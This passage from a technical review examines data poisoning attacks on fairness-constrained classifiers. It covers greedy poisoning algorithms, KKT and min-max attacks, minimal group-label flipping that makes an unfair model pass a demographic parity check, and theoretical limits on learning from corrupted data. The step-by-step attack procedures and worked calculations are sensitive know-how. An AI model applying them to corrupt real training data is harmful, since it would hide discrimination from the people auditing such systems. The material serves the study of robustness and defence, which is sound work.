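where R(y, s) is the average linear loss among people with label y in group s. For a support vector machine, the linear loss is half of one minus the signed distance. The ones cancel, so the stand-in is a quarter of the sum, over the two labels, of the difference between the groups' average distances. The true equalized odds gap takes the larger of two differences in error rate, whereas the stand-in averages over the labels.

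Both stand-ins use the linear score f(x) in place of the function that is 1 for a favourable prediction and 0 otherwise, as described in *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020). This makes the problem convex but gives extreme records too much influence. Suppose a cell has 152 people, all correctly classified at a distance of +1. Adding a misclassified person at −0.1 lowers the average distance by 0.007, while adding one at −20 lowers it by 0.137. Either person raises the cell's error rate by the same 0.65 percentage points.

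*Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and Luxburg, 2020) showed that many such relaxations can leave a model surprisingly unfair, and *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) traces the problem to points far from the decision boundary. Van and colleagues attack the reductions method and exact post-processing, which enforce fairness on the actual rates instead of a relaxation. An extreme record that scores highly on the relaxation may therefore have little effect on these methods.

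### Counting the poison already chosen

Chang and colleagues estimate a record's effect on the gap by adding εn copies of it to the clean data. Van and colleagues add one copy to the clean data and the poisoning records chosen so far, then measure the gap.

The earlier example, with 40 positive records in the smaller group and 320 in the larger, illustrates the difference. Suppose the attacker has already added 100 misclassified positive records to the smaller group, which makes the gap 0.714. The next candidate is a misclassified positive record from the larger group. The copying method rates it as useful because 100 copies of it would open a gap of 0.24 in the clean data. But adding it at this point raises the larger group's error rate from 0 to 1/321 and narrows the gap to 0.711. The newer measure accounts for this, and for the fact that each further record in the same cell adds less than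 the one before.

With the new measure, α = 0.5 may not give prediction loss and fairness equal weight. One more misclassified record in the smaller group raises the gap by only 0.002, or 0.006 after multiplying by a γ of 3. Candidates' prediction losses can differ by whole units, so with this γ, prediction loss would determine nearly every choice unless α were close to zero. However, Van and colleagues define the loss on a dataset as a sum. If they computed γ from that sum over about 2,000 records, γ would be thousands of times larger and the fairness term could dominate instead. It is unclear from their definition of γ whether they did this.

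### The algorithm and its three forms

The attack runs as follows:

1. Train a model on the clean data for 2,000 gradient steps, minimising prediction loss plus λ times the fairness gap.
2. Give each candidate record the score α ℓ(θ; x, y) + (1 − α) γ Δ(θ; D ∪ P ∪ {(x, y)}).
3. Move the record with the highest score from the candidate pool to the poison.
4. Take one gradient step to reduce the average loss on the clean data and all the poison so far, plus λ times the gap on the same data.
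5. Repeat from step 2 until the poison holds εn records.

The three forms differ only in the candidate pool. In the sampling form, the pool contains genuine records. For label flipping, Van and colleagues flip the labels of a random 15% of the pool before the attack starts. This attacker is weaker than in Chang and colleagues' adversarial labelling, where the attacker can choose between the original and flipped versions of every record.

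For feature modification, Van and colleagues flip one randomly chosen binary feature of each record and add the results to the pool. The attack takes about twice as long as sampling, which suggests that the pool holds both the original and the altered records. Van and colleagues count the sensitive attribute among the features and do not say that they exempted it from flipping. If it was not exempt, some altered records differ from the originals only in race, which would help an attacker distort a comparison between races.

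### Three general attacks as baselines

Van and colleagues compared their method with three attacks by Koh and colleagues that are designed to raise test error and don't target fairness. One of these, the influence attack, moves poisoned records along a gradient.

The KKT attack avoids that gradient by choosing the result first. The attacker looks for decoy parameters θ_d, which have a high test error but fit the clean training data fairly well. One way to find them is to train on the clean data plus copies of some test records with flipped labels. Leaving out the regulariser, a learner with a convex loss will settle on θ_d if the training gradient there is zero:

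Σ_D ∇ℓ(θ_d; x, y) + Σ_P ∇ℓ(θ_d; x, y) = 0

This is one of the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker optimality conditions, which give the attack its name. The first sum is fixed, so the attacker only has to find poison that cancels it as closely as possible, without retraining the model or computing a Hessian. For a support vector machine, finding the poison is a convex problem once the attacker chooses how much goes to each class. The attacker tries several splits and several decoys and keeps the combination with the highest test error.

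The min-max attack builds on the online attack from *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, which repeatedly adds the permitted record with the highest loss and updates the model. A learner may fail to fit such records, leaving its predictions on clean data intact. Koh and colleagues therefore accept only records with a low loss under the decoy parameters. On the Enron spam data, this change raised the test error from 10% to 24% in the case least favourable to the attacker.

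### Results under equalized odds

Van and colleagues attacked support vector machines. They filtered and split COMPAS much as Chang and colleagues had, so the clean and test data again leave out the hard cases that the attacker can use.

The table gives averages over five runs at ε = 0.1 for the reductions method with an equalized odds tolerance of 0.12.

| Attack | Test accuracy | Test gap |
|---|---|---|
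| None | 95.0% | 0.108 |
| Random hard examples | 91.5% | 0.076 |
| Influence | 85.0% | 0.089 |
| KKT | 89.0% | 0.136 |
| Min-max | 89.1% | 0.096 |
| Chang and colleagues, sampling | 83.0% | 0.051 |
| New method, sampling, α = 0 | 85.3% | 0.126 |
| New method, sampling, α = 1 | 81.1% | 0.083 |
| New method, label flipping, α = 0 | 84.7% | 0.120 |
| New method, label flipping, α = 1 | 80.3% | 0.088 |
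| New method, feature modification, α = 0 | 90.8% | 0.195 |
| New method, feature modification, α = 1 | 82.8% | 0.063 |

The kind of damage depended on α. At α = 1, all three forms of the attack lowered accuracy by at least 12 points and made the gap smaller than it was on clean data. At α = 0, feature modification nearly doubled the gap and lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

Sampling at α = 0 widened the gap by only 0.018, which may be noise. Van and colleagues report no standard deviations, but Chang and colleagues do for test sets of the same size. At δ = 0.1, their gaps had a standard deviation of 0.06 between runs, both on clean data and under their strongest sampling attack. With that much variation, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of about 0.04. Feature modification widened the gap by 0.087, more than twice that. Van and colleagues' runs may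 have varied less, particularly if they all used the same split of the data.

Changing α also affected accuracy less regularly than the design implies. Feature modification reduced accuracy most at α = 0.8, to 79.1%, compared with 82.8% when the attack targeted only accuracy. Against post-processing, sampling reduced accuracy most at α = 0.5. This is plausible because a constrained learner loses accuracy when it has to remove a fairness gap that the poison created.

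The experiments include no unconstrained learner, so they cannot show how much of the accuracy loss comes from the fairness constraint, or whether an attacked fair model is less fair than an unconstrained one.

### Run times

At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.07, the three forms took 8.8, 9.9 and 16.5 seconds to produce the poisoned records. Min-max took 1,138 seconds, the influence attack 1,569 and KKT 5,503. The method is fast because it only scores existing records and takes one gradient step after each choice. It scores the whole pool once for each poisoned record, which comes to about 560,000 scores for sampling on COMPAS.

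The baselines' times are harder to interpret. Koh and colleagues found KKT the fastest of their three attacks. It reached 17% test error on Enron in 27 seconds, compared with 28 minutes for min-max and 286 minutes for influence, even though Enron has over 5,000 features and COMPAS has only 11 here. The 27 seconds cover only the time to reach that error, not a full search over decoys, which may explain part of the difference.

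But Koh and colleagues designed the influence and KKT attacks to optimise two distinct points whatever the budget, so the attacks' run times should depend little on ε. In the newer experiments, the KKT time rose from 1,634 seconds at ε = 0.025 to 8,400 at ε = 0.15, which suggests a less efficient implementation than the original. The new method is probably still faster, but not necessarily hundreds of times faster.

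### Stricter constraints under the two rules

Van and colleagues also varied the tolerance. The table shows test gaps for the reductions method on COMPAS, with the three forms of the new attack at α = 0.

| Rule and attack | δ = 0.12 | δ = 0.10 | δ = 0.07 | δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds, no attack | 0.108 | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.082 |
| Equalized odds, sampling | 0.126 | 0.148 | 0.164 | 0.185 |
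| Equalized odds, label flipping | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.172 | 0.184 |
| Equalized odds, feature modification | 0.195 | 0.200 | 0.215 | 0.207 |
| Demographic parity, no attack | 0.175 | 0.169 | 0.107 | 0.095 |
| Demographic parity, sampling | 0.195 | 0.168 | 0.109 | 0.099 |
| Demographic parity, label flipping | 0.192 | 0.185 | 0.098 | 0.080 |
| Demographic parity, feature modification | 0.246 | 0.219 | 0.183 | 0.159 |
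| Demographic parity, KKT | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.127 | 0.136 |
| Demographic parity, min-max | 0.201 | 0.204 | 0.182 | 0.167 |

Under equalized odds, a stricter constraint made the attacked model less fair. At δ = 0.05, sampling more than doubled the gap found without poisoning, even though the learner still enforced the constraint on its training data. This trend agrees with Chang and colleagues' results, but it depends on the attacker's aim. At α = 1, the gap under sampling fell from 0.083 to 0.061 as the tolerance tightened.

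Under demographic parity, the attacked models' gap narrowed as the tolerance δ fell, and Van and colleagues conclude that stricter models are less vulnerable. But the clean models' gap narrowed by about as much, so the constraint itself explains most of the narrowing. Compared with the clean model at the same tolerance, sampling widened the gap by 0.020 at δ = 0.12 and by almost nothing at stricter settings. Feature modification widened it by between 0.05 and 0.08 at every tolerance, with no clear trend. Min-max widened it by 0.026 at δ = 0.12 and by 0.072 at δ = 0.05, so by this measure the stricter model was more vulnerable to min-max.

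The post-processing results are better evidence that the two rules respond differently to attacks. With a tolerance of zero under demographic parity, the gap was 0.046 without an attack, and no attack in the comparison raised it above 0.057. Under equalized odds, the gap rose from 0.095 to as much as 0.198.

Group size is a likely explanation. By Blum and colleagues' formula, an attacker at ε = 0.1 can move the smallest cell's error rate by up to 58 percentage points in Chang and colleagues' filtered COMPAS data. The smaller racial group has 39% of the records, so the same calculation limits the change in its acceptance rate to 20 points. Demographic parity compares whole groups, so the learner has less distortion to correct.

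The comparison under the reductions method is also doubtful evidence of how demographic parity behaves under attack, because the method performed poorly even on clean data. With no attack and a demographic parity tolerance of 0.05, it reached 76.8% accuracy with a gap of 0.095. Post-processing had higher accuracy (85.9%) and a smaller gap (0.046).

### The claim to outperform earlier attacks

Van and colleagues report that their attacks reduce accuracy more than the baselines do when α is large, and reduce fairness more when α is small. Their results mostly support this for equalized odds with the reductions method, although at δ = 0.12 the KKT baseline produced a wider gap (0.136) than their sampling or label-flipping attacks did at α = 0. Exceptions are more common under demographic parity and against post-processing.

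Under demographic parity at δ = 0.12, the sampling form of the new attack produced a gap of 0.195, smaller than the gaps from KKT (0.221), which doesn't consider fairness, and from hard examples chosen at random (0.205). The feature-modification form produced the widest gap of the four, 0.246, but at δ = 0.05 min-max produced a wider gap than any form of the new attack. Against post-processing, the influence attack reduced accuracy the most, to 65.3% under equalized odds and 78.4% under demographic parity.

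The significance tests do not cover these cases. Van and colleagues report p-values for accuracy under demographic parity at α = 1 and for fairness under equalized odds at α = 0, and p is below 0.01 in 39 of the 42 comparisons. They report no p-values for fairness under demographic parity, where several baselines did better, and they do not state which learner or tolerance the tests used. Every test compares one attack with another, so none shows that an attack widened the fairness gap relative to training on clean data.

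The comparison with Chang and colleagues is also less convincing than it looks, because the baseline that Van and colleagues describe uses the update rule of Algorithm 1, the weaker of the two algorithms on COMPAS. Their baseline gave a gap of 0.069 at δ = 0.1, where Chang and colleagues had reported 0.12 for Algorithm 1 and 0.29 for Algorithm 2. The new method's largest gap at that tolerance was 0.200. The two papers used different classifiers, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they give no reason to think that the newer attack is stronger than Algorithm 2.

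On the Adult data, Van and colleagues report results only for the three forms of their own attack, at α = 0.8 and δ = 0.1. Accuracy fell and the gap generally rose as the budget grew. Chan and Tong cite the method but compare their own attack only with anchoring, so they don't test Van and colleagues' method independently.

A later experiment isolates more cleanly the benefit to the attacker of considering the fairness constraint. In *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) changed the min-max attack only by penalizing the attacker's estimated model when its fairness gap on clean data exceeds the tolerance. They called this version F-Attack and ran both versions on the Adult dataset, against linear classifiers under an equal opportunity constraint between the sexes. The poisoning budget was 10%, and in each run all the poisoned records had the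 same sex.

Without an attack, accuracy was 81.1% and the equal opportunity gap was 0.038. With male poison, the gap rose to 0.149 under min-max and 0.197 under F-Attack. With female poison, the gap barely changed, but F-Attack lowered accuracy to 76.8%, compared with 80.1% for min-max. However, when the defender first removed records far from their nearest neighbours, min-max with male poison left accuracy slightly lower than F-Attack did (68.0% against 69.5%). Xu and colleagues give no error bars, so the smaller differences may not be meaningful.

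## The fewest group labels an attacker must change to defeat demographic parity (2022)

Most attackers in the earlier papers do as much damage as they can within a given budget. In *Breaking Fair Binary Classification with Optimal Flipping Attacks* (April 2022), Jo, Sohn and Lee instead fix the model that the attacker wants a fair learner to return, and ask how few training records the attacker must alter to get it. If the target is the model that an unconstrained learner would choose, they give an exact answer, and the attacker only has to change some people's recorded group.

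Attacks that alter group records already existed. One of the attacks tested in *FLEA* (2021), which studies learning from several unreliable data sources, inverts the correlation between group and the other data so that the pooled training set looks less unfair. Jo and colleagues found the minimum number of group labels an attacker must change and proved that no smaller number would work.

### What the learner and the attacker can do

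The idealised learner in the theory has unlimited computing power and returns the most accurate classifier among those whose fairness gap on the training distribution is exactly zero. Its classifiers are deterministic and do not take the sensitive attribute as an input.

The attacker knows the whole learning procedure and may change anyone's label or recorded group, but not their features. Any given classifier therefore makes the same prediction for each person before and after the attack. Jo and colleagues measure the size of an attack by the total variation distance between the clean and altered distributions, which here is the share of records the attacker must change.

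Group labels can also be wrong without an attacker. In *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021) mention strategic misreporting and errors in filling in missing entries, as well as malicious actors.

### Hiding a gap of 35 points

Suppose the most accurate model for a population of 1,000 people makes these predictions:

| Group | Favoured | Not favoured | Favourable rate |
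|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 300 | 25% |
| 1 | 360 | 240 | 60% |

A learner that requires demographic parity has to reject this model. The attacker can change that by recording x of the favoured people in group 1 as members of group 0, and y of the unfavoured people in group 0 as members of group 1. The model favours 460 people and turns down 540 whatever the group records contain, so the two recorded rates are equal when group 0 has the same proportions:

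(100 + x) / (300 − y) = 460 / 540

Multiplying out gives

540x + 460y = 84,000

The right-hand side is the difference between the table's diagonal products, 300 × 360 − 100 × 240 = 84,000. This difference is zero only when prediction and recorded group are independent. Moving a favoured record reduces it by 540 and moving an unfavoured record reduces it by 460, so the attacker needs the fewest changes by moving only favoured records. That takes 84,000 / 540 ≈ 155.6 changes, compared with 182.6 for moving only unfavoured records.

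The published algorithm rounds down to 155 and relabels that many favoured members of group 1, chosen at random, as group 0. The records then have 255 favoured people out of 555 in group 0 and 205 out of 445 in group 1, or about 46% in both. The model passes the check, but it still favours 25% of the real group 0 and 60% of the real group 1.

With f for favoured, u for unfavoured and a subscript for the group, the general formula is

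C = |u₀f₁ − f₀u₁| / max(u₀ + u₁, f₀ + f₁)

Jo and colleagues use shares of the population instead of counts. In shares, C equals the gap between the groups' rates, times the two groups' shares, divided by the share of people who get the more common prediction: 0.35 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.54 ≈ 0.156. (Their own fairness gap is the larger deviation from the overall rate, which is 21 points here, not 35.)

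Disguising an unfair model therefore takes few label changes when one group is small. If group 0 had only 40 of the 1,000 people and the rates were still 25% and 60%, about 23 changes would be enough. Those changes would remove more than half of the group, however, and anyone who knew its true size could notice. In the main example, group 0 instead grows from 400 to 555.

### From passing the check to being chosen

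The learner may not return a particular model that passes the fairness check, because many other models pass too. Jo and colleagues prove that with two groups and at least two continuous features, infinitely many linear classifiers are perfectly fair. They rotate a decision boundary around a fixed point. Half a turn reverses every prediction, so the difference between the groups' rates changes sign and must be zero at some angle in between.

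To be chosen, the target must also be the most accurate of the fair models. The attacker can ensure this in two stages:

1. Change labels until the target is the most accurate of all classifiers, fair or not.
2. Change group records until the target looks perfectly fair.

The second stage preserves the result of the first. A classifier's error depends only on features and labels, so changing group records does not affect any classifier's accuracy. The target therefore remains the most accurate classifier overall, and the learner has to return it once it counts as fair.

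If d*(h) is the smallest share of changes that makes the learner return the target h, the two stages give an upper bound:

C(h, D) ≤ d*(h) ≤ the smallest value, over D̃, of [ distance(D, D̃) + C(h, D̃) ]

where D̃ is any relabelled version of the population D on which h is the unique most accurate classifier. The lower bound holds because h must at least look fair, and no set of changes smaller than C achieves that.

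If h is the unique most accurate classifier on clean data, the attacker can skip the first stage. The two bounds are then equal and the minimum is exactly C, so the 155.6 in the example is the true minimum, apart from rounding.

For other targets, the bounds can be far apart. If the target is the fair model the learner would return anyway, the attacker doesn't have to change anything, but the upper bound is still above zero. In an illustration by Jo and colleagues for equal opportunity, the target accepts 25% of the qualified people in one group and 75% in the other, and it is not the most accurate model. Their construction changes 20% of the population: the labels of 15% and the groups of another 5%. The lower bound for the same target is 12.5%, so the true minimum could be well below 20%.

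Under the exact result, an attacker who aims for the unconstrained model cancels the effect of the constraint but leaves the learner no less fair than if it had never had one. In Chang and colleagues' attack, the learners with the strictest constraints had larger fairness gaps on the test data than the unconstrained model. Their attack also lowered accuracy, whereas this one restores the accuracy that the learner had given up for fairness, so a developer who tracks accuracy would see an improvement.

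### How altering records differs from adding them

An attacker who adds records needs about twice as many to hide the same gap as one who changes group labels. In the example, the smallest mixture is about 229 extra favoured people in group 0 and 89 extra unfavoured people in group 1, or 318 in total. Changing a group label has a larger effect because it moves a record from one group to the other, which changes both groups' rates.

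Added records can shift even an unconstrained model because they also enter the learner's prediction loss, but changing group labels has no effect on an unconstrained learner that ignores group. This attack leaves the features and target labels genuine, so checking those for forgeries would find nothing.

The learner satisfies demographic parity exactly on the training data, but the attacker has falsified group labels in that data. The attack therefore defeats the purpose of the constraint even though the learner makes no error.

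The theory assumes that the learner requires exact parity and that the classifier does not use the sensitive attribute as a feature. In practice, many learners allow some gap, so the attacker needs fewer changes. In the example, 133 would be enough if the learner tolerated a gap of 5 points between the two groups. Some classifiers also use the sensitive attribute as a feature, as Chang and colleagues' did. Changing group records then alters the classifier's predictions and its loss, and the theorem no longer applies.

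### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

Jo and colleagues prove their main results for equal opportunity and extend them to demographic parity in an appendix. Under equal opportunity, the two-by-two table contains only people whose label is favourable, and the formula is otherwise the same. Because the rates depend on labels, unlike under demographic parity, the attacker can also remove a favoured person from the table by changing their label. This lowers one group's rate without raising the other's, and the proof shows that it never works better than changing group records.

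For equalized odds, the paper proves only that infinitely many perfectly fair linear classifiers exist when there are two groups and at least five features. The classifiers in that proof accept exactly half of the people in every combination of group and label, so they are no more accurate than a coin toss. The paper gives no minimum number of changes for equalized odds. An attacker could apply the group-changing step separately to people with favourable and unfavourable labels, since changes in one set do not affect the rates in the other. The total number of changes would be the sum of the two, but an attack that needs fewer might exist.

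### Experiments on synthetic data

Jo and colleagues tested the attack under equal opportunity on 6,000 synthetic points. The points had two features and were split evenly between the two labels, and group membership was correlated with the label. The target was a plain logistic regression with an accuracy of 0.88 and an equal opportunity gap of 0.19, measured as the larger deviation from the overall true-positive rate. The attack changed the group label of 3.2% of the training records.

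The three learners were Zafar and colleagues' covariance-constrained classifier, Celis and colleagues' learner designed to withstand altered group records, and *FR-Train* (2020), which uses a clean validation set to resist poisoning. Each entry gives test accuracy, then the test gap, averaged over five runs.

| Attack | Zafar and colleagues | Celis and colleagues | *FR-Train* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79, 0.05 | 0.81, 0.06 | 0.79, 0.03 |
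| Random label changes | 0.77, 0.01 | 0.75, 0.03 | 0.76, 0.02 |
| Random group changes | 0.79, 0.06 | 0.87, 0.18 | 0.81, 0.04 |
| Random changes to both | 0.80, 0.07 | 0.88, 0.19 | 0.78, 0.03 |
| Chang and colleagues, sampling | 0.78, 0.02 | 0.78, 0.03 | 0.77, 0.02 |
| Chosen group changes | 0.85, 0.14 | 0.88, 0.19 | 0.82, 0.08 |

The covariance-constrained learner gave the clearest result. Its gap nearly tripled and its accuracy rose by six points, as the theory predicts, while changing group labels at random had almost no effect. The gap did not reach the target's 0.19. One likely reason is that the attack equalises recorded true-positive rates, whereas this learner limits a covariance used as a proxy for demographic parity.

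Celis and colleagues' learner matched the target's accuracy and gap, but random changes to both labels and groups had the same effect. Jo and colleagues explain that this learner is robust because it relaxes its fairness threshold according to the known amount of poison. The relaxed threshold was probably loose enough to allow a model close to the target whichever records the attacker changed, so this result is weak evidence that choosing records carefully helps the attacker.

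*FR-Train* resisted the attack best, though its gap still rose from 0.03 to 0.08. Its designers had tested it on flipped labels, and its clean validation set contains group records that the attacker cannot alter. The paper reports no standard deviations, so a change of this size is hard to assess.

Chang and colleagues' sampling attack left all three learners with smaller gaps than on clean data. This does not show that the attack is weak in general, because Chang and colleagues used budgets of 10% or more and a pool rich in hard examples. Jo and colleagues proved theorems about demographic parity but did not test them experimentally, and they did not test on real data.

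In *Robust Fair Clustering*, Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2023) later gave an attacker the same power over algorithms that sort people or objects into clusters with a similar mix of groups in each. The attacker changes some group records, queries the algorithm and searches for the changes that most harm fairness among the records left untouched. They measure fairness by balance, which is zero when some cluster has no members from one of the groups. On a set of office images, with 15% of group records under the attacker's control, the attack lowered one algorithm's balance from 0.48 to 0.06, while random changes lowered it to 0.21.

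### A re-test on five datasets

Ruiz Guinazu ran the demographic parity version of the flipping attack on the same five datasets and three models as his gradient-attack experiments. He used plain logistic regression as the target, calculated the number of changes with the formula, and tested five fairness tolerances.

The thesis prints the wrong rule for choosing which records to change. When group 1 has the higher favourable rate, the rule selects unfavoured members of group 1 and records them as group 0, which raises group 1's recorded rate and lowers group 0's. In the worked example, 155 such changes would produce recorded rates of 81% and 18%, widening the gap the attack should remove from 35 points to 63. The original algorithm instead moves favoured people out of group 1 or, if the model favours a majority, unfavoured people out of group 0.

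When group 0 has the higher rate, the printed rule goes in the right direction but makes too few changes if the model gives most people the favourable outcome. The thesis does not report which case applied to each dataset or whether the code followed the printed rule.

On average, the attack raised the maximum-entropy model's demographic parity gap from 0.063 to 0.187 at the tightest tolerance, but added only 0.044 at the loosest. Label changes that exaggerated the disparity could also widen the real gap, because the learner would correct for too large a disparity, but they should lower its accuracy. Accuracy rose slightly at tight tolerances, which suggests that most of the changes made the disparity look smaller, as intended.

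Even so, the figures deserve little weight. Besides misprinting the rule, the thesis describes the tolerances inconsistently, in one place as 1% to 20% of the smallest covariance the model can achieve, which no model could satisfy, and elsewhere as fractions of the covariance scale. It claims that both constrained models are most exposed at tight tolerances, but it gives a before-and-after comparison only for the maximum-entropy model. Under attack, neither model was consistently fairer across the datasets.

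The attack increases unfairness more in learners with stricter tolerances, as the theory would predict, because it pulls every constrained learner towards the same unconstrained model and strict learners start furthest from it. The larger increase does not mean that strict learners end up less fair than loose ones. Plain logistic regression gave identical results with and without the attack, as expected.

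## What any learner can still guarantee on corrupted data

Each attack so far defeated particular learners, and a better learner might have resisted it. In *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, Konstantinov and Lampert prove that in some situations an attacker can make any learner unnecessarily unfair, however much training data it has, and that the damage grows as one group gets smaller. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning is the standard theory of what a learner can guarantee from a sample.

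### Malicious noise

The proofs use an attacker model from 1985 called malicious noise. A clean sample is drawn from the population, and the attacker then gains control of each record with probability α, independently of the others. The attacker can replace those records with anything. The attacker knows the population, the clean sample and the learning algorithm, while the learner has only the corrupted sample.

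The attacker gets a random share α of the records, so the rest still represent the population. Replacing that share therefore has nearly the same effect as adding poison at a budget of ε = α/(1 − α). A budget of 0.1 corresponds to α = 1/11.

Malicious noise limits accuracy even without a fairness rule. Kearns and Li proved that no learner with deterministic predictions can guarantee an error below α/(1 − α), which equals ε. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) states the same limit in terms of the noise rate, which must be below e/(1 + e) for the learner to guarantee an error of e.

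### Two populations that give the same training data

Konstantinov and Lampert adapt Kearns and Li's proof method. They construct two populations that require different classifiers, and an attacker who makes the training data from both look identical. With an attack budget of 0.1 and a smaller group that makes up 20% of the population, the construction gives the following 1,000 loan applicants. Applicants of the same type have identical features.

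| Type | People | Population I | Population II |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | S = 1, repays | S = 1, repays |
| 2 | 150 | S = 0, defaults | S = 0, defaults |
| 3 | 50 | S = 0, repays | S = 1, defaults |
| 4 | 50 | S = 1, defaults | S = 0, repays |

The learner must choose between two classifiers. Both accept type 1 and reject type 2, but one also accepts type 3 and the other also accepts type 4.

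In population I, the classifier that accepts type 3 makes no mistakes. It accepts 750 of the 800 people in the larger group and 50 of the 200 in the smaller one, a demographic parity gap of 0.69. The classifier that accepts type 4 instead makes 100 mistakes, and it accepts all of the larger group and none of the smaller, a gap of 1. In population II, the two classifiers' mistake counts and gaps are swapped.

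The attacker adds 100 records. In population I, these are 50 people of type 3 and 50 of type 4, each with the group and label that their type has in population II. In population II, the attacker does the reverse. Either way, the training data contain 50 records of each version of types 3 and 4. More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. Whatever the learner does, in at least one population it returns the worse classifier with probability at least one half. When it does, its error is 10 percentage points higher and its gap 0.31 larger than necessary.

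In general, let P₀ be the smaller group's share of the population and P₁ the larger group's. For some sets of classifiers and some populations, every learner has at least an even chance of exceeding the better classifier by

error: min{ ε, 2P₀P₁ }

demographic parity gap: min{ ε / (2P₀P₁), 1 }

Both quantities refer to clean data. The second formula gives these values for the excess gap:

| Smaller group's share | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 |
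|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

For equal opportunity, the bound depends on p, the share of the population who belong to the rarer group and have the favourable label, instead of on the group's share. The excess gap is at least ε/(2p), up to a maximum of 1, as long as enough people have the unfavourable label. If a group makes up 20% of the population and half of its members would repay, p is 0.1, and a budget of ε = 0.1 forces an excess gap of at least 0.5, compared with 0.31 under demographic parity.

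These are excesses over the better classifier, which may already be very unfair. In the example, its gap is 0.69 before the attacker increases it. The construction is more worrying when the smaller group is 5% of the population and the budget is 0.095. The better classifier then accepts 95% of both groups, while the other accepts everyone in the larger group and nobody in the smaller. No learner can tell from the data which one to use.

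The result also depends on which classifiers the learner may return. A learner that may accept everyone can always be perfectly fair, though it may be much less accurate. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every set of classifiers, but it does not show that a typical lending problem is this hard.

In two further theorems, Konstantinov and Lampert show that an attacker can harm fairness without reducing accuracy. The learner returns a classifier as accurate as any available, but its demographic parity gap is larger than necessary by at least α/(2P₀), again capped at 1. With a 20% group and a budget of 0.1, that is 0.23. They consider this case more worrying in practice because a drop in accuracy is easy to notice, while bias can go undetected for a long time in a system that does not record the sensitive attribute when it makes decisions.

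### How close a learner can get

Konstantinov and Lampert also prove guarantees for two learners that use only the corrupted data. One minimises the measured error plus λ times the measured fairness gap. The other returns any classifier whose measured error and measured gap are both close to the lowest available. The second guarantee requires that some classifier has both the lowest error and the lowest fairness gap. The second learner must also know α and the smaller group's share, or estimate them by having a small random part of the data checked.

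Both proofs work by limiting how far the attacker can move a classifier's measured gap. With enough data, the replaced records shift the demographic parity gap of any classifier by at most

Δ* = 2α / (P₀/3 + α)

A classifier that does well on clean data therefore still does fairly well on the corrupted data, and one that does well on the corrupted data cannot do much worse on clean data. In the limit of a large sample, the second learner's error is within 6α of the best and its gap within 4Δ*.

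The first of these learners uses ordinary penalised fair training with no special defence, but it must find the exact minimum, which is hard when acceptance rates change in jumps. Its excess error grows in proportion to α, and its excess fairness gap in proportion to α/P₀. The unavoidable damage grows at the same rates, so no method can improve on them in the worst case.

The constants in the upper and lower bounds differ much more. For a 20% group and a small α, the guaranteed limit on the excess gap is about 38 times the unavoidable damage shown by the lower bound. Once α exceeds about 1%, the limit reaches 1 and guarantees nothing. Nearly all the attacks in the earlier experiments used larger budgets than that.

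### Randomised predictions

The learner in these theorems must return one of the given classifiers. If it could instead toss a coin for each applicant in the example to choose between the two, its expected error would be 5% and its gap 0.84 in both populations, so the excess in each would be half of what the attacker could otherwise force.

The same halving holds for accuracy in general. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves that with randomised predictions the best achievable error under malicious noise is half of α/(1 − α), and gives an efficient algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to it. The theorem involves no fairness constraint, but the paper shows that a learner can also reach the optimal error by adjusting a predictor that satisfies calibration and multiaccuracy, two conditions from the fairness literature. Multiaccuracy requires a predictor's errors to average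 about zero within each of many overlapping groups.

Blanc explains that deterministic classifiers do worse than randomized ones only when many records share exactly the same features. When no single combination of features accounts for much of the data, a deterministic classifier can imitate random choice by treating neighbouring points differently.

Blum and colleagues brought randomisation into fair learning under attack by allowing the learner to randomise the predictions of any available classifier h. The modified classifier returns h's prediction with probability 1 − p. Otherwise, it gives the favourable prediction with probability q, regardless of h. The learner may choose p and q separately for each group, so the classifier needs each person's group to make a decision, as Hardt and colleagues' post-processing does. Randomisation can also help on clean data, and *On the Power of Randomization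 in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) identifies when the best randomised fair classifier is more accurate than any deterministic one.

With this freedom, the accuracy that an attacker can destroy depends heavily on the fairness rule:

| Rule | Worst-case accuracy loss |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | proportional to α |
| Calibration | at most proportional to α |
| Equal opportunity | proportional to √α |
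| Equalized odds | constant, however small α is |
| Predictive parity | constant, however small α is |

The loss is the extra error on clean data compared with the best fair classifier. Calibration requires a predicted probability to match the observed frequency in each group, so that in lending, for example, 60% of the people in each group with a score of 0.6 repay their loans. Predictive parity requires the same share of accepted applicants to repay in each group.

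### Why the rules differ

Under demographic parity, the learner can undo the attacker's distortion with little loss of accuracy. Suppose a population of 1,000 has a smaller group of 100, and a fair classifier accepts half of each group. The attacker adds 100 records to the smaller group, all of which the classifier rejects. The group's measured acceptance rate falls to 50 out of 200, or 25%. The learner can restore it to 50% by accepting a third of those it would have rejected in that group. This changes the decisions for about 17 of the original 1,000 people, so accuracy on them falls by at most 1.7 percentage points.

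The size of the smaller group has little effect on the result of this calculation, because an attacker can move a small group's rate a long way, but correcting it then affects few people. The correction changes at most a share 2α/(1 − α) of all decisions, which is about twice the poisoning budget when α is small.

Equal opportunity is harder because poisoned records and real people can share the same features. Suppose the groups are the same sizes as before, half of each group repays, and a perfect classifier is available. The attacker adds only 10 records to the smaller group, labelled as repayers but with the features of defaulters. On the corrupted data, the perfect classifier accepts only 50 of the 60 people labelled as repayers in that group, or 83%.

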